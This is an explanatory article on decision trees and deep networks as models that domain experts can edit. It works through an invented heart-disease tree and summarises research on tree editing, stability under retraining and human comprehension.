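# Decision trees and deep networks as models that domain experts can edit

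## Decision trees, deep networks and what it means to edit a model

A decision tree is a model that reaches a prediction through a sequence of questions about a case, with each answer determining the next question. A deep network makes the same kinds of prediction by calculating with many layers of numerical weights, none of which has a meaning that a reader can state. Both are machine learning models, which means that an algorithm fits them to records of past cases and no programmer writes their rules. The difference between them matters most when a domain expert disagrees with the model. A domain expert is someone, such as a physician or hydrologist, who knows the field the model is about but not necessarily machine learning. The expert can replace a question in a small tree with a better one, but cannot edit a deep network this way because it has no questions.

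Tree learning was developed partly because getting rules from experts was slow. In the 1980s, engineers built "expert systems", programs that ran on a specialist's rules, by interviewing the specialist. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, estimated that this produced a few rules per day, while a system could need hundreds or thousands, and proposed tree learning as a way around the problem. Cendrowska (1987), in *PRISM*, complained that the trees from Quinlan's program could be "incomprehensible and difficult to manipulate", and proposed learning separate rules instead.

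### A small tree for heart disease

The *Statlog (Heart)* dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository records 13 features (facts a model may use) for each of 270 patients. The task is to predict whether a patient has heart disease. The tree below uses three of those features: age, resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate achieved. Its hundred patients are invented to keep the arithmetic short, so the tree should not be used as medical advice.

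```
Maximum heart rate at least 150?
├─ yes: Age at least 60?
│   ├─ yes: Resting blood pressure at least 140?
│   │   ├─ yes: DISEASE       (7 with disease, 1 without)
│   │   └─ no:  NO DISEASE    (1 with, 11 without)
│   └─ no:  NO DISEASE        (4 with, 36 without)
└─ no:  Age at least 50?
    ├─ yes: DISEASE           (25 with, 5 without)
    └─ no:  NO DISEASE        (3 with, 7 without)
```

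Each question is a split, and each of the five end points is a leaf, which holds a prediction. The tree's depth is the number of splits on its longest path, which is three here.

For a patient aged 57 with a blood pressure of 150 and a maximum heart rate of 160, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no, which leads to the leaf "no disease". Blood pressure does not affect this prediction. Working out a model's output by hand for a given case is called simulation, and researchers use it to test whether people understand a model. Each leaf predicts the majority outcome among its patients, so the tree is wrong about 14 of the hundred patients. It misses eight who have the disease and wrongly predicts disease in six who don't.

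### How an algorithm grows a tree

The standard method is greedy. The algorithm scores every possible first split by how well it separates the sick from the well, keeps the best one, and then treats each of the resulting groups as a fresh problem. Quinlan's program, ID3, scores splits by information gain, which starts from a measure of how mixed a group is. For a group with *p* patients who have the disease and *n* who do not, the measure is

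I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

Entropy is 0 bits when everyone in the group has the same label and 1 bit when the group is divided evenly between two labels. The gain from a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by group size.

For the hundred patients, I(40, 60) = 0.971 bits. The question about maximum heart rate splits them into a group of 60, 12 with the disease and 48 without, where I = 0.722 bits, and a group of 40, 28 with and 12 without, where I = 0.881 bits. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.722 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.786, so the gain is 0.971 − 0.786 = 0.185 bits. If "age at least 60" gave one group of 25 with the disease and 15 without, and another of 15 with and 45 without, its gain would be only 0.102 bits, so heart rate would go at the top of the tree. Quinlan's own demonstration used 14 Saturday mornings,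 nine suitable for some activity and five not. The weather outlook had the highest gain, 0.246 bits, followed by humidity with 0.151.

Quinlan considered generating every tree that fits the data and picking the simplest, but judged this feasible only for small problems. The greedy algorithm he used instead may miss a better tree. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, point to newer algorithms that use more computation and can produce more accurate trees.

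An expert who plans to edit the tree should know where its numbers came from. For a feature such as age, the algorithm tries cut-offs between the values in the data, and its score doesn't distinguish a clinically meaningful 60 from an accidental 57.5. Splits lower in the tree are also based on fewer patients. The algorithm used all 100 to choose the first split, but only 20 to choose the blood-pressure question.

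Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would keep splitting until every leaf held only one kind of patient, if the features allowed it. Many of the last splits would fit noise. For example, the tree might separate the four sick patients in the leaf of forty using questions that describe only those four people. Pruning makes the tree smaller by removing such splits, often after checking on a separate set of patients whether a branch improves the predictions.

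### Why a weight is not a rule

A deep network for the same task would take in the same three numbers. It is made of units, or neurons, each of which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, puts the total through a simple curve and passes the result to the next layer. Even a tiny network, with two layers of sixteen units and a single output, has 353 adjustable numbers. Training starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts all 353 slightly in whatever direction reduces the error.

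Now suppose a cardiologist wants to move the age cut-off from 60 to 55. The network has no such cut-off. Age enters through sixteen first-layer weights, each of which is part of a sum with blood pressure and heart rate, and each sum feeds all sixteen units of the next layer. Changing one of those weights can shift the output for nearly every patient, by amounts that depend on the other 352 numbers. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a tree node, which tests a single feature against a threshold, with a neuron, which combines weighted inputs into an activation.

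Researchers who look for neurons with a nameable meaning in larger networks often find that one neuron has several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Concepts also tend to spread over combinations of neurons. Brains may be similar. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts that the human neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to training, because people design the learning procedure but that procedure does not settle what the network learns.

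A model is opaque when a person cannot work out its prediction by reading it. Deep networks are opaque, and so is a collection of several hundred trees that vote on each case, even if each tree is readable on its own. People accept opacity because opaque models often predict better. A readable model's accuracy gap is the accuracy lost by using it instead of the best available opaque model on the same data.

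### The edits a tree allows

An edit changes a model's structure, thresholds or predictions directly, rather than by retraining it on changed data. Chen and colleagues use three basic operations on a tree (insert, delete and update) and treat changing a threshold as a milder intervention than changing the structure. The possible edits to the heart tree are as follows.

| Edit | Example | Whose prediction can change |
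|---|---|---|
| Change a threshold | "Age at least 60" becomes "age at least 55" | Patients aged 55 to 59 with a maximum heart rate of 150 or more |
| Change the feature tested | Cholesterol replaces blood pressure | The 20 patients who reach the blood-pressure question |
| Relabel a leaf | "No disease" becomes "disease" for under-50s with a maximum heart rate below 150 | The 10 patients in that leaf |
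| Add a split | Under-60s with a maximum heart rate of 150 or more get a question about chest pain during exercise | The 40 patients in that leaf |
| Delete or merge branches | The blood-pressure question goes, and its two leaves merge into one "no disease" leaf | The 8 patients who had reached the "disease" leaf there |

With the new age threshold, the 57-year-old whose path used to end at the age question goes on to the blood-pressure question and, with a reading of 150, reaches the "disease" leaf. Suppose that eight of the hundred patients are between 55 and 59 with a maximum heart rate of 150 or more, and that three of those eight have a blood pressure of at least 140. Those three predictions change to "disease" and the other 97 stay the same. If only one of the three has the disease, the edit corrects one mistake and introduces two, and accuracy falls from 86 to 85 per cent. The cardiologist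 can see exactly what the edit did, but three patients are weak evidence against a cardiologist's judgement, so the drop does not show that the edit was wrong.

Adding a single question can also correct many errors. In *SemTree* (2026), where a language model answers the questions in a tree, adding a node for an exemption removed most of the false positives from a content-moderation rule.

### Why an expert would overrule the data

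In the best-known case, a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Lipton (2016) explains in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that asthmatic patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would withdraw the treatment that had produced the pattern. More records of the same kind would show the same pattern, so someone who knows about asthma has to correct the model.

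Sometimes a learned pattern makes no scientific sense. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a physician editing a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built on data from 26,564 child patients. The model rated a body temperature of 96°F as riskier than 95°F, without any physiological reason, and its risk curve had several small dips between 104 and 105.5°F. The physician smoothed these out, worried that a child might die because a reading happened to fall into a dip. This was an additive model, which sums one curve per feature, and not a tree, but trees can need editing for the same reason because they can have accidental thresholds.

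A leaf based on little data is open to the same suspicion. In the heart tree, the leaf for patients under 50 with a low maximum heart rate is based on ten patients, seven of them healthy. If two of those seven had been ill, the leaf would have been evenly split.

Policy can also change, and old records will not reflect the new policy. A hospital that decides to refer everyone over 65, for example, has no past cases in which it did so. Wang and colleagues evaluated their editing tool with seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media, and found that adjusting models to comply with regulations was already common practice.

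Mistakes can also differ in cost. The documentation of the Statlog heart data sets the cost of a missed case at 5 and of a false alarm at 1, but majority labels ignore this difference. In the leaf of ten just mentioned, three patients have the disease, so the label "no disease" costs 3 × 5 = 15, while "disease" would cost 7 × 1 = 7. Relabelling the leaf lowers the cost of the whole tree from 46 to 38. It also lowers accuracy from 86 to 82 per cent, so anyone looking only at accuracy would reject the edit.

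### Following a prediction, grasping the whole, changing it safely

Understanding a model can mean following one prediction or grasping the whole model. Following a prediction in the heart tree takes at most three questions, regardless of the other branches. Grasping the whole tree means knowing all five paths well enough to see, for instance, that it never predicts disease in a patient under 50. Lipton pointed out that a prediction can be easy to follow even in a tree too large to grasp as a whole, because the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the path from the top to a leaf. Guidotti and colleagues therefore measure the two kinds of understanding separately, by the number of conditions on a single path and by overall size, including the number of leaves, each of which amounts to one rule.

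How far down a tree a reader must go also depends on the question. Question depth is the depth of the deepest leaf the reader must reach to answer it. The question about under-50s has a depth of two, because both leaves these patients can reach are at that level. The prediction for a 63-year-old with a maximum heart rate of 160 has a depth of three.

Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network, which weakens the case for recommending trees as such. Each question in a large tree may still be in plain English, but the tree as a whole becomes hard to follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) therefore limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can inspect the entire model and calculate its output.

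To change a model safely, an editor needs to know which cases the change affects and whether it affects some group more than intended. Wang and colleagues give the example of an edit aimed at elderly patients, which affects women disproportionately because women live longer. The model's rules may not reveal this, so the editor also needs data on actual patients, and preferably software that shows who is affected and can undo the change.

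In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, with 43 participants recruited at a university, some participants could only read a distilled tree, which is a tree trained to imitate another model, here a neural network. Others wrote and edited the rules by hand, and they were better at predicting what their model would do. Yet on cases like those the network was trained on, the hand-edited models were right 59.8 per cent of the time, against 78.9 per cent for the read-only ones. Some of that difference came from the experiment's design, because the participants worked from guidelines based on a different set of cases. On cases like those in the second set, the hand-edited models were right 71.4 per cent of the time, against 49.5 per cent for the read-only ones.

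## How a tree's size determines what an edit involves

Editing a tree is difficult partly because of how many splits and leaves it can have. Each two-way split replaces one leaf with two, so a tree built from such splits always has one more leaf than splits. The heart tree, for example, has four splits and five leaves. Each further level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth *d* has at most 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 splits.

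| Depth | Most questions for one prediction | Most splits in the tree | Most leaves | Average patients per leaf in a full tree, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | 32 | about 310 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | about 10 |

In a tree of depth 10, a cardiologist can trace any patient's prediction in at most ten questions, but approving the whole model could mean checking up to 1,023. A lopsided tree, in which every question has a leaf on one side, reaches the same depth with only ten questions, so the number of leaves matters as well as the depth. Experiments also suggest that people find a tree harder to use when the leaf they need is deeper.

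Depth counts a feature again each time a path tests it. In *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure called explanation size, which counts only the distinct features on a path. They compared two trees of the same size and similar accuracy. In the tree from a standard algorithm, the rule for one large leaf gave a range for one feature and limits on two others. In the tree from their own algorithm, the rule for a similar leaf gave only a range for one feature. They also proved that some tree always has the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most twice the minimum plus log *n*, where *n* is the number of cases, but that one tree cannot always achieve the minimum on both measures. An expert needs to know about fewer features to judge a rule with a smaller explanation size, although changing a range can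 still mean editing two splits.

### How far an edit reaches

If every split divides its patients evenly, a split with *k* questions above it receives 1/2^k of all patients. The top split receives everyone, a split with three questions above it receives an eighth, and one with nine above it receives about 20 patients out of 10,000. Real splits are less even. In the heart tree, the blood-pressure question has two questions above it and receives 20 of the 100 patients, rather than the 25 that even splits would give it.

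An edit can affect at most this share. Changing a threshold moves only the patients between the old value and the new one, but near the top of a tree it moves them into branches that the algorithm built from other patients' data. Suppose the cardiologist lowers the first threshold in the heart tree from 150 to 140. A 55-year-old with a maximum heart rate of 145 used to go to a branch where everyone aged 50 or over gets "disease", but now goes to one where everyone under 60 gets "no disease". The algorithm based the second rule on patients whose maximum heart rate was at least 150, and nobody has checked whether it is accurate for patients with lower rates.

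An edit near the bottom of a tree affects only a small group of cases, but there is little data to judge it by. If seven of the ten patients in a leaf are healthy, the true share of healthy patients could plausibly be from about 40 to 89 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). With 700 healthy patients out of 1,000, the range is 67 to 73 per cent. Near the bottom, experts therefore have more reason to trust their own knowledge over the data, but less chance of finding out whether an edit helped.

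Changing a single weight in a deep network can shift the output for nearly every patient. Many of these shifts will be too small to reverse a prediction, but the only way to find out which predictions will reverse is to run the network on a set of cases. With a decision tree, a cardiologist can describe the affected patients before making the edit.

### A one-line checklist that needs twenty leaves

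Some rules that are simple to state need a large tree. Suppose a clinic calls a patient high-risk if at least three of five signs, A to E, are present. A checklist can state this in one line, but a tree has to test the signs one at a time. It can stop after three yeses or three noes, because three noes leave at most two signs present. The table lists every path, with Y for present and N for absent. The last column shows what the clinic must do to each leaf if it lowers the threshold from three signs to two.

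| Answers, in the order A to E | Leaves | Prediction | Edit when 3 becomes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 1 | High risk | None |
| YYNY, YNYY, NYYY | 3 | High risk | None |
| YYNNY, YNYNY, YNNYY, NYYNY, NYNYY, NNYYY | 6 | High risk | None |
| NNN | 1 | Low risk | Add two questions |
| YNNN, NYNN, NNYN | 3 | Low risk | Add one question to each |
| YYNNN, YNYNN, YNNYN, NYYNN, NYNYN, NNYYN | 6 | Low risk | Relabel each as high risk |

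The tree has 20 leaves and 19 splits. Testing the signs in a different order would not make it smaller, because all five signs count equally.

The new policy changes a single number in the checklist but all ten low-risk leaves in the tree. Patients with exactly two signs should move to high risk. There are ten possible pairs of signs, and each low-risk leaf includes patients with exactly one of those pairs. Six of the leaves already have two yeses and need only a new label. Three have one yes and one untested sign, so each needs another question. The NNN leaf has two untested signs, so it needs a question about D and, for patients who have D, a question about E.

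After these changes the tree has 25 leaves. Ten of its splits are now pointless because both answers lead to "high risk". For example, a patient with signs A and B is already high-risk, so testing for C no longer changes the result. Removing those ten splits reduces the tree to 15 leaves.

An editor can easily make a mistake in this process. If the editor forgets to change the leaf YNNYN, the tree continues to classify patients whose only signs are A and D as low risk, but classifies patients with any other pair as high risk. The mistake is hard to notice because the tree still gives a prediction for everyone, and each path looks reasonable on its own.

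A tree for "at least *k* of *n* signs" needs as many leaves as there are ways to choose *k* items from *n* + 1. That is 462 leaves for five of ten signs, but only 11 for "at least one of ten" or "all ten". A checklist is equally short in all three cases, so a tree's size depends heavily on whether the idea suits a tree. Some ideas suit a tree better than a checklist. If a drug is dangerous for children at a high dose and for adults at a low dose, a tree needs three splits, but no checklist that adds up points for age and dose can express the rule.

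### One idea on many branches

The same scattering happens with rules that join a few conditions. Pagallo (1989) called this the replication problem in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*. Consider the rule "refer the patient if A and B are both present, or if C, D and E are all present". The smallest tree tests A first and then B. It has to test C, D and E both when A is absent and when A is present but B is absent, which makes eight splits in total. If the clinic decides that E no longer matters, it has to remove E in two places.

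Replication also makes the rule harder to learn. The patients who have C, D and E end up on different branches, so the algorithm learns each copy of the rule from fewer records. Pagallo noted that the algorithm then needs many more examples, and that without them it may choose the wrong splits or stop too early.

Pagallo addressed this by allowing questions that combine features. With "are A and B both present?" at the top, the tree needs four splits, and with a second combined question for C, D and E it needs only two. Pagallo's program, FRINGE, finds such combinations automatically. It grows a tree, joins the last two tests before each positive leaf into a new feature, and then grows another tree that can use the new features. On an artificial problem with ten alternative conditions, the final tree had ten splits, each testing one whole condition, so an expert could edit any condition in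 one place.

FRINGE did not help with majority rules, though. Pagallo tested it on "at least six of eleven", for which an ordinary tree needs 924 leaves, and both FRINGE and the standard algorithm performed poorly. *Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms* (Murphy and Pazzani, 1991) handles this kind of rule by letting a single split test whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. The clinic's tree would then have one split, and lowering the threshold would again mean changing one number, but each question would take longer to read and answer.

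### Questions that make no difference

A path can also include questions that don't affect its prediction. In the heart tree, a patient with a maximum heart rate of 160, an age of 65 and a blood pressure of 150 reaches a "disease" leaf after three questions. The heart rate is irrelevant here, because if it were below 150, the patient would take the other branch and still reach "disease" for being over 50. Three of the tree's five paths contain an unnecessary feature like this.

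This can mislead an editor. A cardiologist who thinks the 65-year-old's prediction is wrong might try raising the heart-rate threshold, because the first question on the path is about heart rate, but the prediction would stay the same. To change the prediction for everyone over 60 with high blood pressure, the cardiologist would have to edit both sides of the tree.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that some redundancy in a tree's paths is unavoidable. Their example is the rule "positive if any of *m* features is present". Any tree that represents this rule exactly must have a path on which the first *m* − 1 features are absent and the last is present. That path has *m* tests, although the last feature alone settles the prediction. They also found redundant features on between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths in published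 trees that other researchers had optimised to be small. On one path, two of the five features were enough to settle the prediction.

Izza and colleagues also showed that software can quickly remove this redundancy from an explanation. An editing tool could therefore show an expert which answers matter for a patient. The tree would stay the same, however, so the expert would still have to edit the full paths.

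### Explaining one tree, many trees and a network

Computer scientists have also worked out how hard it is to compute explanations for different kinds of model. A task is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A task is NP-hard if no algorithm runs this fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The table below summarises results from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025). "Harder still" means that the task would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly.

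| Task | One tree | Many trees that vote | One neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether some of a patient's features are enough to settle the prediction | Tractable | Hard | Hard |
| Find the fewest features whose values must change to reverse the prediction | Tractable | Hard | Hard |
| Find the fewest features that settle the prediction | Hard | Harder still | Harder still |

The problem in the last row is hard even for a single tree. A practical alternative is to find an explanation from which no feature can be removed, though a shorter one may exist. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is tractable.

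Both groups of researchers found that a collection of voting trees remains hard to explain even when each tree has a small fixed size, but reducing the number of trees does help. Bassan and colleagues' algorithms for the first two tasks take time roughly proportional to *m*^k, where *m* is the number of leaves per tree and *k* is the number of trees. With 20 leaves per tree, three trees give 8,000 combinations of leaves, and a hundred trees give about 10^130.

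Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. That advice suits a computer better than a human reader, who may be unable to grasp even one deep tree. The results do not measure human understanding. They also concern the worst case, and programs can often explain particular models faster.

In a collection of 301 trees that vote by simple majority, changing one tree can affect the outcome only for patients on whom the other 300 are split 150 to 150. A cardiologist who wants to move an age threshold would therefore have to find and change it in many trees, each of which may use a slightly different cut-off.

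### How retraining can erase an edit

Models need retraining as new records arrive, and a small change in the records can produce a very different tree. In the heart data, for example, the heart-rate question had a gain of 0.185 bits, which put it at the top. Suppose the records also include whether each patient has chest pain during exercise. Of the 41 patients who do, 28 have heart disease, and of the 59 who don't, 12 have it. The chest-pain question has a gain of 0.172 bits, so heart rate stays at the top.

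Suppose a nurse corrects the record of one patient with heart disease to show chest pain during exercise. The group with chest pain now has 29 patients with the disease out of 42, and the group without it has 11 out of 58. The gain rises to 0.190 bits, and chest pain replaces heart rate at the top. The algorithm then grows every lower branch from different groups of patients. If the cardiologist had changed "age at least 60" to "age at least 55" on the old left-hand branch, the new tree may not have that branch.

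Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, attribute this instability to the many trees that have nearly equal accuracy but very different structures. They demonstrated the instability on the records of 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. A tree trained on half of the records had a depth of four and used five features, but retraining on all of the records produced a tree with a depth of two that used two features.

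More training data can improve accuracy without preserving an edit. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), which discusses the method's use in physics, notes that the different trees perform equally well if the training sample is large enough. But an expert's edit belongs to the structure of one tree and may not carry over to another that performs equally well. In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) distinguish predictive stability, where a model's predictions change little after retraining, from structural stability, where its internal form changes little. Hand edits depend on structural stability. Côté and Côté also warn that large changes between versions can make domain experts distrust a model.

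Several methods make retraining less disruptive. Bertsimas and Digalakis train many trees on the older records and many more on the full set, then choose a new tree that is both accurate and close to the older ones. In the sarcoma example, the trees before and after retraining differed only by a small shift in one threshold. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) describes a method for retraining trees that predict numbers. The method adds a penalty whose strength varies with the model's uncertainty about each case. For insurance models other than single trees, Côté and Côté found that measures such as keeping the tuning settings fixed made successive versions much more alike, with almost no loss of performance.

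More stable trees can be somewhat less accurate. Bertsimas and Digalakis measured this on six medical datasets using AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Choosing the most stable tree instead of the most accurate one reduced the average distance from earlier trees by 38 per cent and lowered the AUC from 0.80 to 0.76. The stable trees were also smaller, averaging about 44 nodes instead of 56. On three of the six datasets, they had a higher average AUC than trees chosen by the usual tuning procedure, so a team that now uses that procedure might lose little accuracy by switching.

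These methods keep a new tree close to what the algorithm learned before, which may not include an expert's manual changes. In the pneumonia case, even a perfectly stable algorithm would relearn the harmful rule about asthma. The expert's correction would survive only if the algorithm had to obey it as a constraint, or if someone repeated it after each retraining. Repeating an edit is simple if the new tree still contains the split the expert changed. If chest pain has replaced heart rate at the top, the expert has to work out again where the new age threshold belongs.

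## Experiments on how well people read trees and networks

To edit a tree, or to find the right place for an old edit after retraining, an expert first has to read the tree correctly. Researchers measure this by showing people a model and asking questions about it. Few participants were experts in the model's subject, and the models were small, so the results may not hold for working physicians.

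### Reading tasks with small trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked people 98 questions about trees that classify animals. The trees came from a public dataset of 101 animals in seven classes, such as mammals and birds, with features such as whether an animal has feathers and how many legs it has. The researchers chose this subject because it needs only elementary biology. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and a depth of 2 to 7.

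Of the 69 people who took part, 52 finished. Those 52 were 26 computing students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course, 19 researchers with a doctorate in data mining, and 7 other IT specialists with little or no experience of decision trees. The other 17 participants, nearly all students, answered only the first group of questions. Instead of payment, respondents saw after each task how their results compared with the best, average and worst so far. In interviews afterwards, they described the survey as a competition, so they may have tried harder than people do in everyday work.

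Four of the six tasks had right answers. The table gives a similar question about the heart tree for each.

| Task | What respondents did | Similar question about the heart tree | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Worked out the prediction for one case | What is the prediction for a 63-year-old with a maximum heart rate of 160 and a blood pressure of 130? | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
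| Explain | Worked out which values would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which don't matter for a case to get a different prediction | What would change the prediction for a 45-year-old with a maximum heart rate of 140 to "disease"? | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agrees with a statement | Does the tree predict "no disease" for everyone under 50? | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
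| Discover | Found the unusual property of a small group within a class | Which value is unusual among patients with the prediction "disease"? | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

In the "explain" example, the simplest answer is that the patient's age would have to be at least 50 and the maximum heart rate stay below 150, while blood pressure doesn't matter. In the "discover" example, the unusual value is a maximum heart rate of at least 150, which only 8 of the 38 patients with that prediction have. In the remaining two tasks, respondents gave opinions by rating how hard each of 11 trees was to understand and comparing pairs of trees side by side.

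The "explain" task most resembles planning an edit, because an editor who wants to change a patient's prediction also needs to know which splits determine it. Respondents got about one in eight of these answers wrong, even though no tree had more than 11 leaves.

Data-mining experts did much better than students on the harder tasks. The experts got 96 per cent of the "explain" questions right, compared with 83 per cent for the students, and 89 per cent of the "discover" questions, compared with 64 per cent. On "classify" questions, the experts were right 99 per cent of the time and the students made about three times as many errors. The two groups did equally well on "validate" questions. Piltaver and colleagues concluded that surveying only students could give biased results.

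A cardiologist is probably not an expert in data mining, so the students' results may be the better guide to how a cardiologist would do. But even the students had taken a data-mining course, which many physicians have not. A physician's medical knowledge might make up for the lack of training, but the survey could not test this because everyone in it already knew about the animals.

### Question depth and the number of leaves

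Piltaver and colleagues varied one property of the trees at a time. For example, they compared questions one level apart in question depth, using trees with the same number of leaves and the same number of answers per split. In the "classify" task, the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16. No other property of the trees had as strong an effect on time and difficulty.

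Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only on nontrivial questions. Someone who needs a leaf near the top of a tree can ignore the rest of the tree. In the "validate" and "discover" tasks, the number of leaves mattered nearly as much as question depth, because people had to look at more than one path.

In the three harder tasks, people gave fewer correct answers to questions about deeper leaves, but the decline was not statistically significant. The survey therefore shows that people are slower to use deep leaves and find them harder, but only suggests that they misread them more often. Mistakes matter more to an editor, since a few extra seconds do no harm.

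Respondents judged the difficulty of whole trees mainly by the number of leaves. Across the 11 trees, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Its correlation was 0.88 with the total number of nodes (splits and leaves together), 0.57 with depth and 0.17 with the number of answers per split. In side-by-side comparisons, more than 90 per cent of respondents found a tree with four leaves easier to understand than one with ten. But they had no clear preference between two nine-leaf trees, one with a depth of two and the other with a depth of four.

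Question depth therefore matters most for following one prediction, and the number of leaves matters most for understanding the whole tree. However, the 0.97 correlation is between averages, and individual respondents often differed from the average by up to one step on the five-step scale.

Piltaver and colleagues warned against extending their results to large trees. Their 11 trees had only 3 to 11 leaves, and none had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", so the survey cannot show at what size readers give up. The researchers did not see this as a drawback, because people rarely use large trees in practice. But it matters for editing, because an algorithm can easily produce a tree with 50 leaves, and a team then has to decide whether to prune it before showing it to an expert.

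### Scoring a tree by the length of its paths

Counting leaves ignores how far down they are. Piltaver and colleagues therefore proposed two measures based on paths. The first adds up the depths of all the leaves:

c₁ = Σ w_l d_l

Here d_l is the depth of leaf *l*, and w_l is a weight that the user can choose. The second measure replaces the depth with the sum of the number of possible answers, b_i, to each question on the path:

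c₂ = Σ w_l (Σ b_i)

With all weights set to 1, the heart tree scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 on the first measure. Each of its questions has two possible answers, so it scores twice as high on the second, 24. The two measures can rank trees differently only if some questions have three or more answers.

If each leaf's weight is its share of the patients, the first measure becomes the average number of questions per patient, which is 2.2 for the heart tree. This average can help an editor judge how much work an extra split adds for the people who use the tree. Adding a question about chest pain to the leaf with 40 patients raises the average to 2.6, but adding one to the leaf with ten patients raises it only to 2.3. Counting leaves would not distinguish these two edits, because both increase the number from five to six.

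With equal weights, the first measure correlated with the difficulty ratings at 0.74 and the second at 0.90. Weighting the second by the number of cases in each leaf raised its correlation to 0.94. Neither measure predicted the ratings better than a count of leaves. Unlike a count, however, they let a user give more weight to some leaves, such as those that predict a dangerous disease, and so prefer trees that reach them quickly.

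A single score also assumes that different readers have trouble with the same trees. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, a 2023 workshop paper, describes a study that instead trained users on trees for cancer referrals and predicted which tree they would understand. A hospital with several equally accurate trees could use such predictions to choose one its staff are likely to understand.

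### Names, drawings and wording

Some changes make a tree easier to read without removing any leaves. In the side-by-side comparisons, respondents rated the versions from −3 to 3, where 3 meant one version was much more comprehensible than the other. The table shows their average ratings.

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | The same tree as plain text | 2.31 |
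| Tree with 4 leaves | Tree with 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for features and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Diagram with colours and pie charts | Simpler diagram | 1.1 |
| Shallower branches always on the left | Branches in random order | 0.56 |

Respondents had already answered many questions about trees in the coloured style, so familiarity may partly explain why they preferred it, as Piltaver and colleagues acknowledged. The result for names is more useful to an editor. Respondents thought meaningful names helped almost as much as cutting a tree from ten leaves to four. Pagallo's FRINGE program made trees smaller by combining several tests into one new feature, but some of that benefit could be lost if the new feature has no name that an expert recognises.

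People took longer to check statements that contained a negation and made more mistakes with them. These effects were larger than those of any property of the tree's structure, such as question depth or the number of leaves. An editor who adds a split about smoking should therefore ask "does the patient smoke?" rather than "is the patient a non-smoker?"

### Decision tables may be easier to read

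A tree is only one way to present a set of rules. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with decision tables and two kinds of written rule. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and afterwards voted tables the easiest to use.

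The tasks concerned credit scoring and the tables were "single-hit", according to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), which means that each case matches exactly one entry. The heart tree looks like this as a single-hit table:

| Maximum heart rate | Age | Resting blood pressure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 150 | At least 60 | At least 140 | Disease |
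| At least 150 | At least 60 | Below 140 | No disease |
| At least 150 | Below 60 | Any | No disease |
| Below 150 | At least 50 | Any | Disease |
| Below 150 | Below 50 | Any | No disease |

Each leaf of the tree is a row in the table, and a reader can find everything about age by looking down one column. But a format that is easier to read can be harder to edit. To lower the age threshold from 60 to 55, the cardiologist has to change one split in the tree but three cells in the table. If the cardiologist forgets to change the third cell, a 57-year-old with a maximum heart rate of 160 and a blood pressure of 150 matches two rows with opposite predictions. Software could link the three cells to prevent this. Huysmans and colleagues tested only reading, so their result does not show which format an expert should edit.

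*The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness*, an older Slovenian experiment, compared four ways of showing an expert system's contents: tables of rules, trees, three-dimensional graphs and numerical weights. Participants rated trees clearly above the other ways of showing logical rules, and only trees did not become harder to understand as complexity increased. The two experiments used different kinds of table, so the design of a table may matter as much as the choice between a table and a tree.

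### Convincing rules and usable rules

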